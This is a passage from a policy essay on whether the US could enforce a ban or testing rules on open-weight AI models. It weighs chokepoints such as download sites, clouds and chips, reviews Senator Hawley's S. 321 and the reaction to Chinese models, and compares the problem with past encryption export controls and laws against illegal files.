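MacCarthy argues that American law can reach the companies that store and run models, and the size of the files supports his argument. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, fills 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least seven chips, and most users would rent a server with eight, for about $16 an hour at the price assumed earlier. MacCarthy accepts that some copies would survive a ban, but he expects ordinary companies to find a forbidden model about as attractive as stolen credit card numbers are now.

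### What each point of control would stop

In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends largely on where officials apply the ban. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

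The obvious place to start is the download sites, such as Hugging Face. It could remove a named file within minutes of an order and block exact copies by their hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, which changes if anything in the file does. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it already checks model files this way for security. But five minutes of fine-tuning would give the model a new hash. The site would then have to compare the weights themselves, which usually stay close to the original after light fine-tuning. Even that comparison would miss a model trained from scratch on the forbidden model's outputs. People could also use a Chinese download site or a file-sharing network. Downloading the 500 gigabytes would take about 11 hours on an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits a second.

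A U.S. ban on all models derived from Chinese weights would also affect America's allies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which had some government funding and was Japan's largest model when it appeared in March, is a version of DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model also builds on a Chinese one. Outsiders discovered Rakuten's use of DeepSeek from the configuration files published with the weights, but a more secretive developer could have edited those files.

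Cloud companies are an effective place to control business use. Airbnb, for example, says it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped offering a model, most companies would lose it the same day. A customer who rents bare chips and loads the weights privately is harder to stop, because the cloud company would have to look inside the customer's machine. Foreign clouds are harder still to control. OpenAI's Dean Ball warned that frightening the big clouds away from Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Some models don't need a cloud. The smaller gpt-oss runs on a good laptop, and in 2025 hobbyists ran a compressed version of DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight R1 on a desktop computer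 that cost about $10,000.

Banks and card companies could refuse to pay foreign services that run a forbidden model. Congress used this method against online gambling in 2006, which made illegal betting sites harder to use, though offshore ones still take American bets. Nobody pays to download open weights, so payment controls would miss everyone who runs a model privately. The controls may become more useful as Chinese companies start to charge for their models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Sanctions could stop an American company from signing such an agreement.

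Businesses respond to pressure much weaker than a criminal penalty. The two committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, about their use of Chinese models. Anysphere, now owned by SpaceX, had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, although no law required this. Smaller companies attract less attention. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) points out that this figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines, because they create no billing records. A company may also not know which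 model it is using if a supplier has renamed it.

Chip controls affect models that laboratories have yet to train. The November rule on remote access requires licences when overseas data centres supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, and in July the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether Moonshot and others had obtained restricted American chips, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026). Both could delay the next Chinese model, whether open or closed, tested or untested, but neither affects weights that are already public. Inside the United States, tracking chips is probably the best way to find a developer who ignores a testing rule, since a run of 10^26 operations occupies about 32,000 H100s for three months. But someone who removes the refusals from a finished model needs only a few chips for a short time.

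How much these gaps matter depends on the harm. If a ban stops 700 of a thousand fraudsters from using a model, the public probably suffers much less fraud. If a ban stops four of five groups that want a model's help with a deadly virus, the remaining group can still start a pandemic, and the most determined groups are the least likely to give up when Hugging Face removes the file. A ban on published weights would therefore do more against common crimes than against the rare catastrophes that supporters of inspection mostly cite.

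### Senator Hawley's import ban

Senator Hawley made the first serious American proposal against Chinese models, eight months before his testing bill. He introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), S. 321, on January 29, 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would forbid importing AI technology "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China" and exporting AI technology to China. It would also ban joint research with Chinese universities and companies, and investment in many Chinese AI firms.

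S. 321 borrows its trade penalties from the export control law in the U.S. Code and sets its own for research.

| Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Importing or exporting AI technology | Wilful | $1 million and, for a person, 20 years in prison |
| The same | None specified | Civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Research in China or with a Chinese institution, or passing research to one | Intentional | $100 million for an organisation, $1 million for a person, and loss of federal grants, contracts and licences |
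| Investing in or lending to certain Chinese AI firms | Knowing | The penalties for breaking emergency sanctions, including up to 20 years in prison if wilful |

Anyone who broke the research ban would also lose access to federal financial assistance for five years, and the government could sue for three times its losses. The bill would add the research offence to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, so a green-card holder who worked with a former professor in Beijing could face deportation.

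The text does not mention downloading, but it counts software as technology, and a court could easily treat a file that arrives from a Chinese server as an import. A student who downloaded DeepSeek without knowing of the law would probably not have acted wilfully, so prison would be unlikely, but the civil fine does not require wilfulness. The maximum fine is $300,000 or twice the file's value, whichever is greater, so for a free file it would be $300,000.

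The import ban in S. 321 also has a large gap, because it would not forbid anyone to possess or run a Chinese model. A company could download every Chinese model during the first 180 days, keep them, fine-tune them and give copies to other Americans. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act closes this gap for the systems it covers by punishing possession, but it also reaches people who merely kept a file.

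The export ban might do more harm to American open projects than the import ban would do to Chinese ones. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that if an American researcher published code and a Chinese institution downloaded it, the law would treat the download as an export. S. 321 makes no exception for published work and has no compute threshold, so volunteers who adapt a model to a regional language could break the law by uploading it. To be safe, they would have to check who was downloading it. A second article in Just Security, on export bans for software, concludes that such identity checks would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

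Gupta and Reddie also doubt that officials could police the ban. It defines AI so broadly that it covers almost any program, and tools such as PyTorch, which most laboratories use to build models, contain code from engineers at Chinese companies. In early 2025, they described the federal teams that would monitor compliance as threadbare. With so many potential offenders and so few investigators, prosecutors would have to choose whom to charge, and the bill contains no criteria for choosing. S. 321 went to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegiList's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* shows no later action. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in early January 2027.

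### Washington after Kimi K3

The idea returned in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Officials had already been considering restrictions for a year. The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. After K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) took the threat as a sign that the administration had settled its internal debate.

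Officials discussed security warnings, limits on what federal agencies may buy, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all of them. A list of banned models would be much easier to obey than S. 321, because hosts could check their files against the list, but it would need a new entry for every renamed version.

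Stout noted that putting a company on the Entity List would not have stopped Americans from downloading its weights. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), however, describes a listing as effectively blocking access to a company's technology without a licence. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, was already on the list when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. The House committees report that Zhipu's newest model is the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model the National Institute of Standards and Technology has identified.

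The administration then moved towards leniency. On August 4, officials told American companies that its exemption of open-weight models from the voluntary tests also covers Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Around the same time, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

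An order made public in October bans DeepSeek from the systems of civilian federal agencies. The House committees' report of November 20 proposes extending the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. It does not propose a general ban. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because a model can end up inside other products under another name.

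The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). According to the same story, a federal website had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. As of early December, no federal rule stopped private American companies or citizens from downloading and running Chinese models. A fine for untested American releases would therefore have left the strongest substitutes, Chinese models, available.

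### Beijing's own limits

That could change without any action by Congress. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. According to ASPI, the talks covered both open-weight and closed models, as well as penalties under the national security law for leaking AI technology. An official court journal had summarised a proposal to keep the most sensitive models from public release or confine them to domestic use. Two of Reuters' sources said officials feared someone would use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese software. Any limits might apply only to future models, since neither Beijing nor Washington can recall published weights.

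Beijing has sent conflicting signals about open models. Homeland Security Newswire notes that Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions, while a Chinese standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. In November, the House committees still described the restrictions as something Beijing had reportedly considered. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro that month, so the government had not stopped every advanced release.

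American penalties look futile mainly because a Chinese laboratory will publish something similar, so the sceptics would lose much of their case if Beijing also imposed limits. If both countries checked models before release, dangerous models would have far fewer sources. MacCarthy wants the two governments to work towards this and, as leverage, would make American testing a condition of selling any model in the United States. *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (The News International, 2026) reports that in July both countries signed a statement of 21 Asia-Pacific economies in favour of open-source AI with "strong security assurance", but that phrase doesn't commit any of them to testing models. Brookings warns that an outright American ban on Chinese models would invite retaliation and make cooperation less likely.

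### What the encryption controls achieved

The United States has tried before to stop software from crossing its borders. Until the late 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon, which is why Bernstein needed a licence to publish Snuffle. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Customs agents investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Because the rules did not cover printed books, PGP's supporters later printed its source code, shipped the pages to Europe and scanned them into computers.

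The controls worked much better on large companies. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption to Americans and gave foreigners a version with 40-bit keys, which a French student broke in eight days in 1995 using spare computers. Most people abroad used what the companies shipped, so the controls weakened ordinary encryption for several years. They also made software less secure long afterwards. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could force a connection to use them. In January 2000 the government largely gave up and let people publish encryption source code after notifying it. The Atlantic Council cites this as one of several times the US government treated a technology as the threat and turned to prohibition too early.

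Weights are easier to control than encryption in some ways. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description in a few weeks, so foreigners hardly needed the American version, but nobody can build a frontier model from a description without the chips and money for a training run. Encryption also ran on any home computer, whereas the largest models need servers. Nobody could smuggle weights out as a book, because a trillion weights would fill 400 million pages at two characters per weight and 5,000 characters per page.

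In the 1990s, people got around American export controls on encryption by taking source code abroad in print, but model weights can be sent over the internet. Foreign competition is also stronger now. The American lead in encryption software disappeared because programmers elsewhere could build an equal product, and Chinese laboratories are now within months of the best closed models. If only an American open model had a certain ability, a control on American releases could delay its spread until somebody abroad published a model with the same ability.

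### Laws against illegal files

MacCarthy points to copyright-infringing files and child sexual abuse images as material that governments outlaw although they cannot delete every copy. American law makes possessing the abuse images a crime and requires online services to report those they find. In 2023 the national clearinghouse received more than 36 million reports. The images still circulate, but people rarely encounter them on ordinary websites, and police can arrest those who collect them.

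Three features of that system would be hard to reproduce for weights. First, services recognise known images by a fingerprint that survives cropping and resizing, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour completely while its file name stays the same, and a moderator cannot judge a model by looking at it. Second, nearly every country outlaws the images, so few lawful sites will host them, but Chinese sites would go on hosting Chinese weights. Third, the images have no legitimate use, so a service that deletes too much harms almost nobody. A host that deleted models as readily would also remove harmless ones, such as a model that summarises legal documents.

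Copyright is a closer comparison, because most people who want a song, like most who want an open model, mean no harm. Courts shut down the music-sharing service Napster in 2001, and its users moved to other services, some of which had no central company to sue. Illegal copying fell later, when people could cheaply stream almost any song. Uren sees the same remedy in the House committees' proposal for a national programme of American open-weight models. Such models would draw ordinary companies away from Chinese models without a ban, but would not attract someone who wants a model because it has no safeguards.

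A ban can also fail because the government stops enforcing it. According to the newsletter polispandit, the American law against TikTok took effect for one weekend, when the app stores complied, and then a presidential order suspended it. TikTok needed app stores and its own servers to reach its users, so it was far easier to cut off than model weights that people have already downloaded.

### Would releases move abroad or become anonymous?

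No government appears to have fined anyone for publishing untested weights, so there is no direct evidence on whether such penalties could be enforced. The encryption controls show that software work can move abroad. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system based in Canada, built strong encryption into it partly because Canadian rules let them ship it worldwide. In 1999 the American company RSA opened an Australian subsidiary to sell encryption that it could not easily export from home. ASPI also mentions government investigations in China of AI startups that had moved abroad.

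A large American laboratory would find it harder to move abroad than a small group that only fine-tunes models, which could upload its files from another country. The laboratory needs tens of thousands of chips for training, and its staff, investors and customers are mostly in the United States. Congress could also apply the penalty to American citizens and companies wherever they publish, as sanctions law does.

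A company that spends $140 million on training wants credit, customers and often further investment, and an anonymous upload brings none of them. But others can release a company's weights without its consent. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted the files on a file-sharing network. Meta had some copies taken down, but others kept circulating. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a model by the French company Mistral, which said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it.

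People who modify public models have the least to lose by hiding. Their work costs little, and those who publish models with refusals removed often use pseudonyms already. A heavy fine would probably lead more of them to do so, and requiring a host to record who uploads what would catch only those who stayed on its site. Penalties would therefore bind the few companies that train very large models much more reliably than the many people who modify them. The most important check under a testing rule is the one before the first release, when only one party holds the weights and the state has its best chance of finding who is responsible.
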